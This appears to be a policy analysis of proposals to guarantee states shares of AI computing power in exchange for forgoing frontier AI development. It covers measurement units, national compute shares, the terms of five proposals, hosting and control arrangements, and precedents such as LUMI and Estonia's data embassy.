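# Guaranteed Shares of Computing Power as an Inducement for States to Forgo Frontier AI

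## What is a compute allocation, and why would a state accept one?

A compute allocation is an amount of computing power, or "compute", that an international agreement guarantees to a state. The compute comes from the specialized chips that train and run AI models. In some proposals for AI agreements, a state promises not to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in return receives an allocation for other uses of AI. The state that makes this promise is the forgoing state. The data center that supplies the compute may be in the forgoing state or abroad, and the country where it is located is the host state.

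A state might offer others compute in exchange for holding back on advanced AI because that AI could endanger people well beyond the country that builds it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest that making access to AI's benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols could encourage states to cooperate. The benefits they consider include compute, access to finished AI systems and a share of the money that AI earns.

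The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its members to help one another with equipment, materials and information. It does not guarantee any state a specific amount of this help.

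### Floors, ceilings and units

"Quota" is a slippery word for this kind of promise. A fishing quota is a maximum and a hiring quota is usually a minimum. Suppose an agreement puts the number 10,000 (chips, say) next to a country's name. What the country ends up with depends on how one reads the number, and on how many chips it could have obtained without any agreement:

| Meaning of "10,000" | Country that could get 2,000 chips unaided | Country that could get 30,000 chips unaided |
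|---|---|---|
| A floor: a compute allocation | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| A ceiling: a compute cap | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Both at once: a compute quota | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Because the poorer country gains from the floor and the richer one loses under the ceiling, they would have opposite interests when negotiating the same number. From here on, "allocation" means only the floor, "cap" means only the ceiling, and "quota" means a fixed amount that is both.

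Chips also differ greatly in speed, so analysts count in H100-equivalents, which measure the performance of a mixed stock of chips relative to one H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated new AI data centers by mid-2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) divides a system's speed in the lowest-precision number format its chips support by the H100's speed in 8-bit format, though one table compares 16-bit speeds instead. According to the paper, the unit has no standard definition, so a treaty would have to specify one.

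An H100-equivalent is a measure of how fast hardware can work. AI researchers measure the amount of work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Based on the figures in Pilz and colleagues, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit format. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, though in practice they would perform much less because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An agreement could therefore promise a state a number of chips or a yearly budget of operations on someone else's chips. It could also promise reserved capacity, which is part of a data center that the operator sets aside for one state's use, regardless of who owns the hardware.

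None of these units measures usefulness very well. *AI chips*, a collection of data and analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which a count of arithmetic speed leaves out. Two states with nominally equal allocations could therefore serve quite different numbers of people.

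### What a state could do with it

Training produces a model. Chips process a huge body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as translating a form or summarizing a patient's records. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Once training is over, many copies of the model can run at the same time.

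*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of training does not depend on how many users a country has, while the cost of inference grows with each user. A country of five million people would need as much compute as a country of five hundred million to train a given model, but perhaps a hundredth as much to run it for everyone. A small state that forgoes frontier training therefore gives up the part of AI on which it gets the worst return.

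A state that forgoes frontier AI could still do a lot with its allocation. It could take a model with published weights and train it further on its own languages, laws or medical records, which takes far less compute than building the model did. It could run the result for schools, hospitals and tax offices. Its scientists could train specialized systems for narrow problems, and Sastry and colleagues note that such systems have shown impressive abilities in some domains on much less compute than frontier models use. A 2025 *New York Times* article, republished by the NZ Herald, describes people already trying to do some of this. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up, is building a language model for African languages on rented machines outside the continent, and its staff cram their work into the morning, when American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. In Argentina, the computer scientist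 Nicolás Wolovick runs one of the country's most advanced AI computing hubs from a converted university room, and his best students regularly leave for places with better chips.

These uses are not marginal. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers.

The chips a state uses for permitted work can usually also train a frontier model, so the state could use its allocation for a forbidden training run, which is known as breakout. The breakout time is the time from the start of that run to a finished frontier model. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. It allows a fixed allocation to do more useful work each year, but it also reduces the compute a state would need to train a forbidden model of any given capability.

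### Who has compute now

The widely used figures for 2025 give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These are shares by location, based on data from Pilz and colleagues, who assigned each AI supercomputer to the country where it stands. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" its 75%, but they cite an Epoch AI page, based on the same data, on which it "contains" about three-quarters of the total. The dataset held 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU as of March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covered only 10–20% of world capacity. They think the shares are broadly right and the true amounts five to ten times higher, which would have put the EU between 250,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

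Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a newer estimate, dated October 27, 2026, based on customs records. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This is again a count by location, and it leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same release, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, which means the gap is widening.

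The two Chinese figures, 15% and then 10%, can't be read as a straightforward fall, because one describes supercomputers in operation on a single date and the other describes chips that arrived over several years. The choice of unit matters at least as much. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts China's share at about 11% by electrical power and only about 5% in H100-equivalents, this time counting by owner. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If a treaty fixed national shares, China's starting point could be anywhere from about 5% to about 18% of the world's supply, depending on what the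 treaty counted.

The same forecast puts Europe's share at roughly 5% in 2026, measured by location, compared with about 25% of world GDP. Its definition of Europe extends beyond the EU to include Norway and the United Kingdom.

Compute looks more concentrated when counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Oxford survey of nine large cloud providers, reported in the NZ Herald, found that at the end of 2024 the American firms among them operated 87 AI computing hubs, 63 of them outside the United States. Such a hub in Frankfurt would count as European by location and American by owner. Neither count shows who uses the chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers train and run their models on hardware that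 belongs to someone else.

Most countries have little AI computing power. The Oxford survey found AI hubs in 32 countries and none in more than 150 others. It covered only nine companies' cloud regions, so it missed university machines like Wolovick's, but those are small.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that would be 171,000, and the 10,000 in the example above would be about 0.06%. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so an allocation set as a fixed number of chips would quickly become a smaller share of it.

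### Why compute can be offered at all

Data, algorithms and trained models make poor inducements because they are easy to copy, and a state that has received a copy keeps it even if it later breaks the agreement. Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is different because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a very concentrated industry produces it. Their argument is about regulation, but most of these properties also make compute suitable as an inducement.

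An operator can divide a data center's compute among many users, give each a defined share, and meter what each one consumes. The recipient can put its share to any permitted use, which a gift of one medical AI system, for example, would not allow. The operator can cut off a user by closing its account if the chips are in a host state's data center. If they are in the forgoing state, the supplier can still withhold replacements and upgrades, though that is a slower and weaker threat.

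Metering can show fairly easily that a state used 10,000 chips for a month, but it is much harder to determine what the state used them for. The amount of use is enough to show that the supplier kept its side of the bargain, but verifying that the state has forgone frontier AI may require knowing what the chips were used for.

Compute is also scarce. Europe 2031 argues that chip makers are already producing at close to maximum capacity, so hosting more compute in Europe would change who has the chips but not how many there are. An allocation scheme would face the same constraint, so promising a state 100,000 H100-equivalents would mean taking them from other buyers, most of whom are American companies that already plan to use them.

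### Reasons to accept, and to refuse

Abecassis and colleagues say that states without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, bad terms of trade or a sudden loss of service, while a state that avoids them falls behind economically and militarily. An allocation would make this choice less severe because it would give the state a right to computing capacity. The state could use that capacity to run models of its own choosing, which it could not do with access to a foreign company's chatbot. Compute may also be worth more than the equivalent sum of money, because a bigger budget does not get a state onto the United States' list of countries with open access to advanced chips. The United States left Kenya off that list several months after hosting its president at a state dinner in 2024.

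How much a state gives up by promising to forgo frontier AI depends on the state. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce projections in which the leading training run costs $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, while the leading cluster of chips costs $5.7 billion and then $20.6 billion. Most governments were never going to spend that much, so they would be giving up very little. The other side would also gain little, although even a poor state's promise has some value if it also rules out hosting someone else's frontier project. The United States and China have the most to give up and the least need of anyone's compute. The offer makes most sense for the countries in between. Abecassis and colleagues want these same countries to pool their resources and build frontier models together, which they believe is feasible within a few years given much more investment. A government that shares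 that belief would want a lot in return for dropping the idea.

A recipient state might object to a compute allocation on two grounds, both of which Dennis and colleagues raise about benefit sharing in general. First, the allocation may be redundant if markets would spread the benefits anyway. A state that can rent all the compute it wants has no reason to give anything up for a guarantee. Second, the allocation may become a tool of coercion. Compute appeals to the supplier because the supplier can switch it off, and that should worry the recipient most. An allocation under a foreign operator's control could reproduce the dependency it was supposed to relieve.

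A forgoing state would also need models to run on its chips. It would have to rely on models that others had trained, and in practice on those with published weights. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by about three months in some capabilities and by more than six months overall. They expect security agencies to press for an end to publication as models become more dangerous, and an agreement to restrain frontier AI might well add to that pressure. Before signing, a forgoing state would want to know which models it could run on its allocation and whether anyone could later revoke its license to use them.

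## Who has proposed offering compute to states that hold back, and on what terms?

Five proposals from 2023 to 2025 would offer states compute, or the right to buy it, in return for some restraint on AI. None specifies an amount of compute or a formula for calculating it. Most require less than a promise to forgo frontier AI. Typically, a state must regulate its AI developers and let outsiders check that it does so, and those developers can then keep building advanced models. One proposal does ban frontier training, but for every member, including the United States and China.

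### AI systems first, compute as an extra

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international safety standards for powerful AI and might check whether states follow them. States might decline to join, so in its only sentence on compute as an inducement, the paper suggests making access to AI technology or "computing resources" conditional on taking part. A footnote adds that the cloud industry and the chip supply chain are concentrated in a small number of countries, which is presumably why the condition looks enforceable. The paper does not specify how much compute a member would get or who would provide it.

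Ho and colleagues say much more about sharing finished AI systems. Their Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would buy access to advanced models from leading developers, or pay for suitable new ones, and pass them on to countries that private companies serve badly. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. Another is the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Collaborative could also reward restraint by admitting only states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI, though Ho and colleagues present this use as more speculative.

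A general-purpose AI system powerful enough to be a worthwhile reward can also do harm. The proposed answer is to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or to admit only states that have already joined the governance regime. The problem is worse with compute, because a supplier can test a model before handing it over but can't know in advance what a recipient of compute will run.

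*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes the exchange part of a broader agreement. Its title echoes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which sought to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk AI away from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for accepting the other two commitments. A member could still have a frontier AI industry if its developers met the common safety standards, and the agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities.

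Recipient states could choose from a list of benefits that includes compute, in the form of "dedicated inference capacity", as well as subsidized access to advanced models, help adapting models to local needs, domestic capacity-building and cash. Dedicated inference capacity is a form of reserved capacity, and limiting it to inference would let a country run models for its hospitals without giving it the means to train a rival to the best ones. That limit would need to be enforced. O'Keefe mentions hardware mechanisms that might stop exported chips from being used for certain risky purposes, but he calls them speculative and doesn't connect them to this offer.

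He deliberately does not specify an amount, arguing that needs differ from state to state and that the likely recipients should say which commitments they would find attractive. He gives two reasons to be generous: China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions, and some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's benefit-sharing programs have fallen short of their promises. The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute, although he notes that arms control bodies have often struggled for money.

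O'Keefe also points out that a state could accept compute and model weights, leave the agreement, and keep both, a problem any compute allocation would have to solve. His package would cut expelled members off from frontier hardware and software, but they would keep the chips already in their country. Capacity that the supplier can switch off remotely would avoid this, but would create the dependency described earlier. He wants benefits that empower recipients and are robust to their defection, and leaves their design to later work.

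### Pools and subsidies

Dennis and colleagues examine in more detail how compute could reach other countries. They first question the simplest method, buying chips for other governments. This would often run against the interests of leading AI states, which want to accumulate chips and, in some cases, to control who else gets them.

They suggest a shared pool instead, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund together. States or international organizations would set up the pool and grant access according to criteria worked out with the intended users, which could include where a user is located and whether the work would benefit low- and middle-income countries. Alternatively, governments, philanthropists, international organizations or the AI and cloud companies themselves could subsidize compute for selected developers. The subsidy could pay for chips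 or for cloud access, which the funder could scale up or down as needs changed.

Neither arrangement is a compute allocation. A pool with admission criteria can reject applicants. A subsidy lowers the price of compute without reserving any, so when chips are short a developer may be unable to buy compute even at the subsidized price. The compute would also go largely to developers, whereas governments make the promises in an international agreement. A government might welcome cheap compute for its universities and start-ups, but it couldn't plan a national health service around their grants.

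Dennis and colleagues describe something close to a bargain in which a state forgoes frontier AI. In their version, leading states could promise a portion of their financial windfalls and useful technologies to states that might otherwise pursue risky AI programs. If the promise is credible, a recipient may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering an uncertain race. Compute would be an obvious addition, but they don't include it in this particular exchange.

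Dennis and colleagues also report a reason why offering compute might backfire. In some models of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, sharing technology narrows the gap between the leader and a lagging state, which raises the laggard's chance of winning and draws it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Compute seems especially prone to this effect, since it is an input to the training runs that the offer is supposed to prevent. Dennis and colleagues suggest monitoring as a remedy, so the offer has to come with a way of checking what recipients do.

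Recipients also face risks. If a country builds its plans around shared benefits and the supplier then withdraws them, the country may end up more vulnerable than if it had never received the offer. Strict conditions could also prevent it from building independent capabilities. Dennis and colleagues give a restriction on developing competing AI models as an example of such a condition. A state that forgoes frontier AI would be accepting more or less that restriction, so the bargain is the kind of arrangement they warn about. The state would have to decide that the compute was worth more to it than the independence it was giving up.

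The value of the compute depends partly on whether the country has internet access and AI researchers. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. A smaller amount of compute that comes with internet connections and training for people might be worth more to some governments than a larger amount alone.

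### Permission to buy chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rewarding compliant states with the right to import advanced chips. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and check whether states follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied. The idea comes from Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. A state that did not comply could regain access to chips by correcting its behavior.

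Belfield gives two reasons why the condition would have force. First, the best chips become outdated within years or even months, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Second, the supply chain is very concentrated. Many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. The active participation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough to enforce the condition.

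A compliant state would have to pay for its chips, and nobody would guarantee it any. The value of permission to import depends on why the state lacks chips. The country in the earlier example could get 2,000 chips unaided. If it lacks the money for more, permission to import adds nothing. If it could afford 30,000 but export controls hold it to 2,000, permission lets it buy another 28,000. The agreement therefore offers most to rich importers and very little to poor countries. Belfield expects that states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI in 2024, might resent limits on their access.

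Permission to buy chips is also valuable only to a country that would otherwise be refused them. A country that can already buy freely gains nothing when the agreement begins, and joins to keep its access. Belfield writes that states will want to take part for this reason once the regime exists. China, which American export controls had already cut off from the most advanced chips, would gain a path to looser restrictions. Belfield nevertheless thinks the International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

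In return, a state would regulate its frontier developers, track its advanced chips and keep them out of excessively risky training runs. It could still train frontier models. His timetable puts the conditional exports last, after a chip registry, a system for recording who holds each chip, and new hardware security features, so a government would have to accept a good deal of monitoring before receiving chips.

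### Keeping chips under inspection

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ask for much more in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (David Abecassis is not the Abecassis of the *Blueprint*.) They want governments to postpone AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task, potentially for decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, considers such AI an extinction risk. Every member of their draft treaty would be a forgoing state, because the treaty would ban training runs above a fixed size and restrict research that makes AI more capable. People could go on using existing models.

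Their explicit offer is only part of one sentence, which says that benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage states to join. The draft articles show what such access would involve. Members could keep their AI chips, and private owners would retain ownership, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility under inspection. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial.

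As under the Secure Chips Agreement, a member would get permission but would still have to find the money. Two other features of the draft make that permission worth less to a poorer state. The draft lets its governing council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that no country can build up enough to break out quickly. Production would be enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. The draft also has no rule for dividing these chips among members, so unless the council added one, the richest buyers would probably get most of them.

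The other provision would let states outside the agreement rent chips in members' data centers through the cloud, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this if necessary, but the draft doesn't do so. A small country that rents all its compute would therefore lose little of it by staying out.

It might lose security, however. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, whether or not their state has joined. Scher and colleagues count members' ability to make and own chips without provoking a "protective response" from other states as a positive incentive. A government may well value this assurance that others will not treat its data centers as a threat, but it is a different kind of inducement from a supply of compute, and a much more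 coercive one.

The draft also tries to stop states from leaving the agreement with their hardware. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its larger clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that intended to cheat would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear activities despite sanctions.

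They come closest to a compute allocation in an appendix, which describes six stages leading from today's situation to the full treaty and beyond. In the second stage, governments would establish "pooled resource mechanisms" so that countries could benefit from advances in AI without the cost of fully independent programs. This is the basic exchange, access to a common resource in place of a national program, but the appendix doesn't specify how large the pool would be or how it would be funded and managed.

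### What the offers leave blank

The table sets out the terms on which each proposal would supply or permit compute.

| Proposal | Who would receive it | How much | In return for | Under whose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | States that join a governance regime | Blank | Following safety standards and perhaps accepting monitoring | Blank |
| O'Keefe | Member states, especially in the Global South | Blank | Regulating frontier AI and helping to keep high-risk AI from non-members | Blank, though expelled members lose further access |
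| Dennis and colleagues | Mainly developers in or serving poorer countries | Blank | Possibly joining international safety agreements | Whoever runs the pool or pays the subsidy |
| Belfield | States that comply with an international agency's safeguards | Whatever they can buy | Regulating frontier AI and tracking chips | The buyer, with exporters controlling future supply |
| Scher and colleagues | All members | Whatever they own or can buy | Giving up large training runs, restricting research and accepting inspections | The owner, under rules set by the United States and China |

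The proposals omit amounts of compute for different reasons. O'Keefe and Dennis et al. want the recipients to help settle the terms, so giving a figure would be premature. Belfield and Scher et al. leave the distribution of chips to the market, so they need no figure. A general reluctance to use numbers doesn't explain the omission by Scher et al., whose draft treaty limits the size of undeclared clusters, allows up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year, and gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. These numbers all concern what members may not do or how others will check on them.

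An offer of dedicated inference capacity is hard to assess if it doesn't state an amount. The supplier could keep its promise with a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and the recipient would have no grounds for complaint. The recipient's own promise would be much more definite, because a state either has a frontier training program or it doesn't. A cautious government would want both promises to be equally precise before it signed.

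Duration is as important as quantity, and the proposals are even less specific about it. None of them commits a supplier to replace aging chips or to increase the supply as the rest of the world's compute grows. Belfield's point about obsolescence also applies here. If advanced chips lose their value within a few years, a single delivery gives a state only a temporary benefit, even though its promise to forgo frontier AI might have no end date.

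### Who decides which uses are allowed?

The value of a right to compute "for allowed use" depends on which uses are allowed. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, a technical body would write most of the detailed rules, supervised by an Executive Council. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Either could veto any decision of the technical body, and the council could make new decisions only by consensus.

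Suppose a health ministry in another member state wants to train a medium-sized model on its patients' records. Running an existing model on its chips would normally be allowed. For a new training run above a certain size, even if it were well below the size that is banned, the ministry would have to submit a report containing all the training code and data and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the records. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. The training method would also have to be on a list of approved techniques.

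The ministry might avoid some of this, because the technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its head considers safe. But the rules could also become stricter at short notice. If delay would pose a security risk, the head could change the training limits immediately for up to thirty days, after which the change would need the council's approval. If inspectors could no longer tell whether a data center was doing forbidden work, its operator would have to switch off the AI hardware.

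A member that disagreed with a decision could raise a dispute, but it would end up before the same council. Members could also recommend amendments to the treaty, but the council could ignore them. Countries other than the United States and China would have almost no power in this procedure, though they would at least know before joining who will decide and how.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) would let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders under verification. One objection is that it has no procedure for deciding which uses of compute are allowed. Verification can establish what a data center is doing, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable, and many cases are ambiguous. Training a model to discover drugs may also teach it about poisons, and a model that helps programmers may help with AI research. If governments haven't agreed on who settles such cases,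 they will have to argue about each one while expensive hardware sits idle or keeps running. A state with a compute allocation would be in a weak position if its supplier could cut it off during the argument.

The two plans show that a procedure has to be quick, because AI methods change fast, and hard for any one government to abuse. The draft treaty achieves speed by concentrating power in a small group. A larger council would be fairer to recipients, but if it still decided by consensus, each new member government could block a decision.

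### Alternatives to the offer

Plan A also removes much of the reason for offering compute as compensation. If companies in many countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders, their governments haven't forgone frontier AI and have nothing to be compensated for. Permission to catch up should appeal to countries with serious AI ambitions, but it is worth little to a country with no company capable of doing so, just as permission to import chips is worth little to a government that can't pay for them.

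The Oxford-led *Blueprint* rejects the bargain from the recipient's side, proposing instead that middle-sized powers pool their compute and build frontier models together. Its plan looks similar to the pools in the other proposals. Dennis and colleagues want a pool to spread the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues want one so that countries don't need independent programs. Yet a pool large enough to serve dozens of countries might also be large enough to train a frontier model, and its members could decide to do so. Anyone offering a pool as a reward for restraint would need a rule against that, and a way to enforce it even if all the members acted together to break it.

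The legal scholar Peter Salib, writing in October 2026, relies on the threat of restricting trade instead of an offer of compute. A threat uses up no scarce chips, doesn't supply the other side with hardware it could later use for breakout, and doesn't have to be carried out if it works. But restricting trade also hurts the country that imposes the restriction, so the target may doubt that it will happen. The threat also has less effect on states that trade little with the countries making it.

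Most of the proposals that offer benefits also include penalties. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might refuse to import AI from countries without international certification, much as they can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the UN's aviation agency. Belfield would withhold chips, and Scher and colleagues add economic sanctions and visa bans. A compute allocation would differ from a promise not to apply these penalties only if it gave the state more compute than it could have obtained before anyone proposed an agreement.

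## Where would the compute sit, who would control it, and how would its use be checked?

The proposals give little detail about who would control the promised compute. Control depends largely on where the chips are, and less on who legally owns them, because whoever holds a machine can switch it off or lock inspectors out. A state that owns ten thousand chips in another country can't use them if the host turns off the power. If the chips were on its own territory, it could send in police to take control of them, even if it was only renting them.

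A forgoing state could keep the chips on its own soil, rent reserved capacity from a cloud company, take a share of a data center that several countries run together, or own a national reserve in a data center abroad. The table gives the typical case for each.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who sees the workloads | Who can cut the state off | Could the state seize the chips? |
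|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own soil | The state or a local company | The owner | The operator and any inspectors the state admits | Nobody quickly, though suppliers can withhold replacements | It already holds them |
| Reserved capacity from a cloud company | The company | The company | The company, at least in outline | The company, its home government or the host state | Only if the data center is on its territory |
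| Share of a jointly run data center | A joint body or its members | An operator in the host state | The operator | The operator, the joint body or the host state | Only if it is the host |
| National reserve hosted abroad | The state | Its own staff or a contractor | The operator | The host state, or suppliers over time | No, but the host state could |

Real deals can mix these. At the US–UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, American companies are to run chips on Emirati soil.

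A state that gives up frontier AI would be best served by having its share of the chips on its own territory, where its hospitals could keep using them during a diplomatic dispute. But other states would worry most about breakout under this arrangement, because the state could also keep using the chips if it broke its commitment and began developing frontier AI.

Reserved capacity in data centers abroad needs no construction and little local electricity, so a poor state could start using it within weeks. But the supplier could close the account in minutes, and its home government could order it to do so even if the company didn't want to. If the data center were in the forgoing state instead, that state's government could take over the building, although it would then have to run the machines without the company's engineers or software.

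A national reserve abroad serves as a deposit with the supplier, because the forgoing state would probably lose it by breaking the agreement. To protect itself, the state could choose a host other than the supplier, or divide the reserve between two hosts so that neither could cut off more than half. Dividing it would also reassure the supplier, because using two separate sites makes a very large training run harder but still lets the state run finished models well.

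### LUMI and the fifty-fifty rule

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is a working example of a jointly run data center. It is part of an EU program set up because, according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018), no single European country had the resources to develop a full supercomputing industry alone. The EU's supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, owns LUMI, and a consortium of eleven countries hosts it, according to CSC, the Finnish computing center that operates the machine. LUMI's website lists Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, among the consortium's countries.

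LUMI's *Resource allocation* sets out the rule for dividing the machine. Half of the resources belong to the Joint Undertaking and half to the consortium countries, and each country's part of the second half depends on its contribution to LUMI's funding. If a country paid *c* and the whole consortium paid *C*, then

country's share of LUMI = ½ × *c* / *C*

Consortium countries divide half of LUMI in proportion to their funding, so a country that provided a tenth of the consortium's money would get 5% of the machine. NAISS's *LUMI Sweden* reports that the Swedish Research Council paid about 3.5% of the funding and that a corresponding share is reserved for Swedish research. If the 3.5% refers to total funding, Sweden has about 7% of the consortium's half. Each country allocates its own share as it likes. The Joint Undertaking awards the other half by peer review, with up to 20% of that half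 available to industry. Researchers from consortium countries can apply for time from both their country's share and the Joint Undertaking's half.

Each partner country gets computing time on LUMI, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). No partner has its own hardware, and everyone's jobs go through the same queue. This is efficient because one country can use capacity that another leaves idle, and it works well for jobs that can wait, such as climate models. But a hospital that needs an answer while the patient is in the room can't wait in a queue. LUMI keeps a "director's share" for urgent work, such as simulations during an epidemic, but grants it case by case.

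Individual users have few guarantees. Under LUMI's (2026) general terms of use, a user may run only work that serves a purpose approved before the account opened. CSC may access users' content for security and maintenance, suspend an account without notice if it has a justified suspicion of misuse, and end any service at any time. It does not guarantee that the machine will be available. A project that has used too little of its time by the halfway mark loses some of what remains, and disputes normally go to the District Court of Helsinki. The member governments presumably have firmer agreements with one another, but a ministry's programmers would work under these terms. They are acceptable for a research group, but a state would be foolish to accept them in return for giving up frontier AI.

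Even the owner and the host don't have complete control. The export rules of LUMI (2026) forbid any use that breaks American export restrictions or sanctions, because American vendors included those restrictions in their contracts. If CSC suspects a breach of export rules, it has to inform Finland's foreign ministry. A Swiss scientist who uses a European-owned machine in Finland therefore has to follow American rules. A forgoing state that chose a neutral host to escape American influence might find the same clauses in the hardware contract.

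European governments have also accepted a limit on how they use shared compute. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, summarizes the 2018 rules as reserving the EU's share of computing time for civil applications. A ban on frontier training would be much more specific, and some users would have stronger reasons to break it.

EuroHPC JU (2026) says that the successor machine, LUMI-AI, will also allocate computing time according to investment. It puts the budget at €387.8 million, half from the Joint Undertaking and half from a consortium of six countries. Users should get access in 2027. Norway is contributing €20.4 million, and Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) says that Norway's share alone will provide more computing power than Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer. A small country can therefore do better by buying a share of a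 large machine abroad than by buying its own.

Under the rule, a country that pays nothing gets no compute. For a forgoing state to receive a LUMI-style share, another government would have to pay that state's contribution, and the agreement would have to make clear that the compute time belongs to the recipient, even if the sponsor later regrets paying.

### Can servers abroad have immunity and still be inspected?

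Estonia has dealt with the fear of a host state differently. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to set up what is usually called a data embassy, a set of Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg data center that hold copies of essential databases such as the population and land registers. If an attack disabled the servers at home, the Estonian state could keep functioning from the copies. Diplomatic law did not clearly cover servers with no diplomats present, so the two governments wrote a separate treaty. It makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy's. Luxembourg's authorities need Estonia's permission to enter, and they may not search or seize the servers.

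A state that forgoes frontier AI could ask for the same terms for a national reserve of chips. The host would then have no legal right to seize the reserve, but it would still be physically able to, since it would control the roads and the power lines. Estonia and Luxembourg are allies with little reason to quarrel. With a less friendly host, immunity would mainly make interference more diplomatically damaging.

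On its own, this sort of immunity would undermine an agreement on frontier AI. It is meant to keep outsiders away from the servers, so a state that had forgone frontier AI could invoke it just when other states had become suspicious.

But the state that owns the servers can waive this immunity, and it could do so in advance for named inspectors only. Governments already accept IAEA inspectors on their own territory, where a state's rights are stronger than in any embassy. A treaty could therefore keep the host's police out of the building and let international inspectors in. The treaty would have to grant this permission for as long as the chips last, because a state that can consent visit by visit can also refuse. The Joint Undertaking that owns LUMI works under a mild version of this arrangement. European Union rules provide that auditors and anti-fraud investigators should have access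 to the premises they need in order to examine its contracts.

The treaty could also treat the hardware and the data differently. Estonia's agreement protects the contents of databases, whereas compute inspectors mostly need to know how many chips there are and what type of work they are doing. Inspectors could examine the racks, electricity meters and activity logs while the stored data remained immune. Training would be harder to check, because an inspector might have to see the code and some of the records to confirm that a run is only adapting a medical model.

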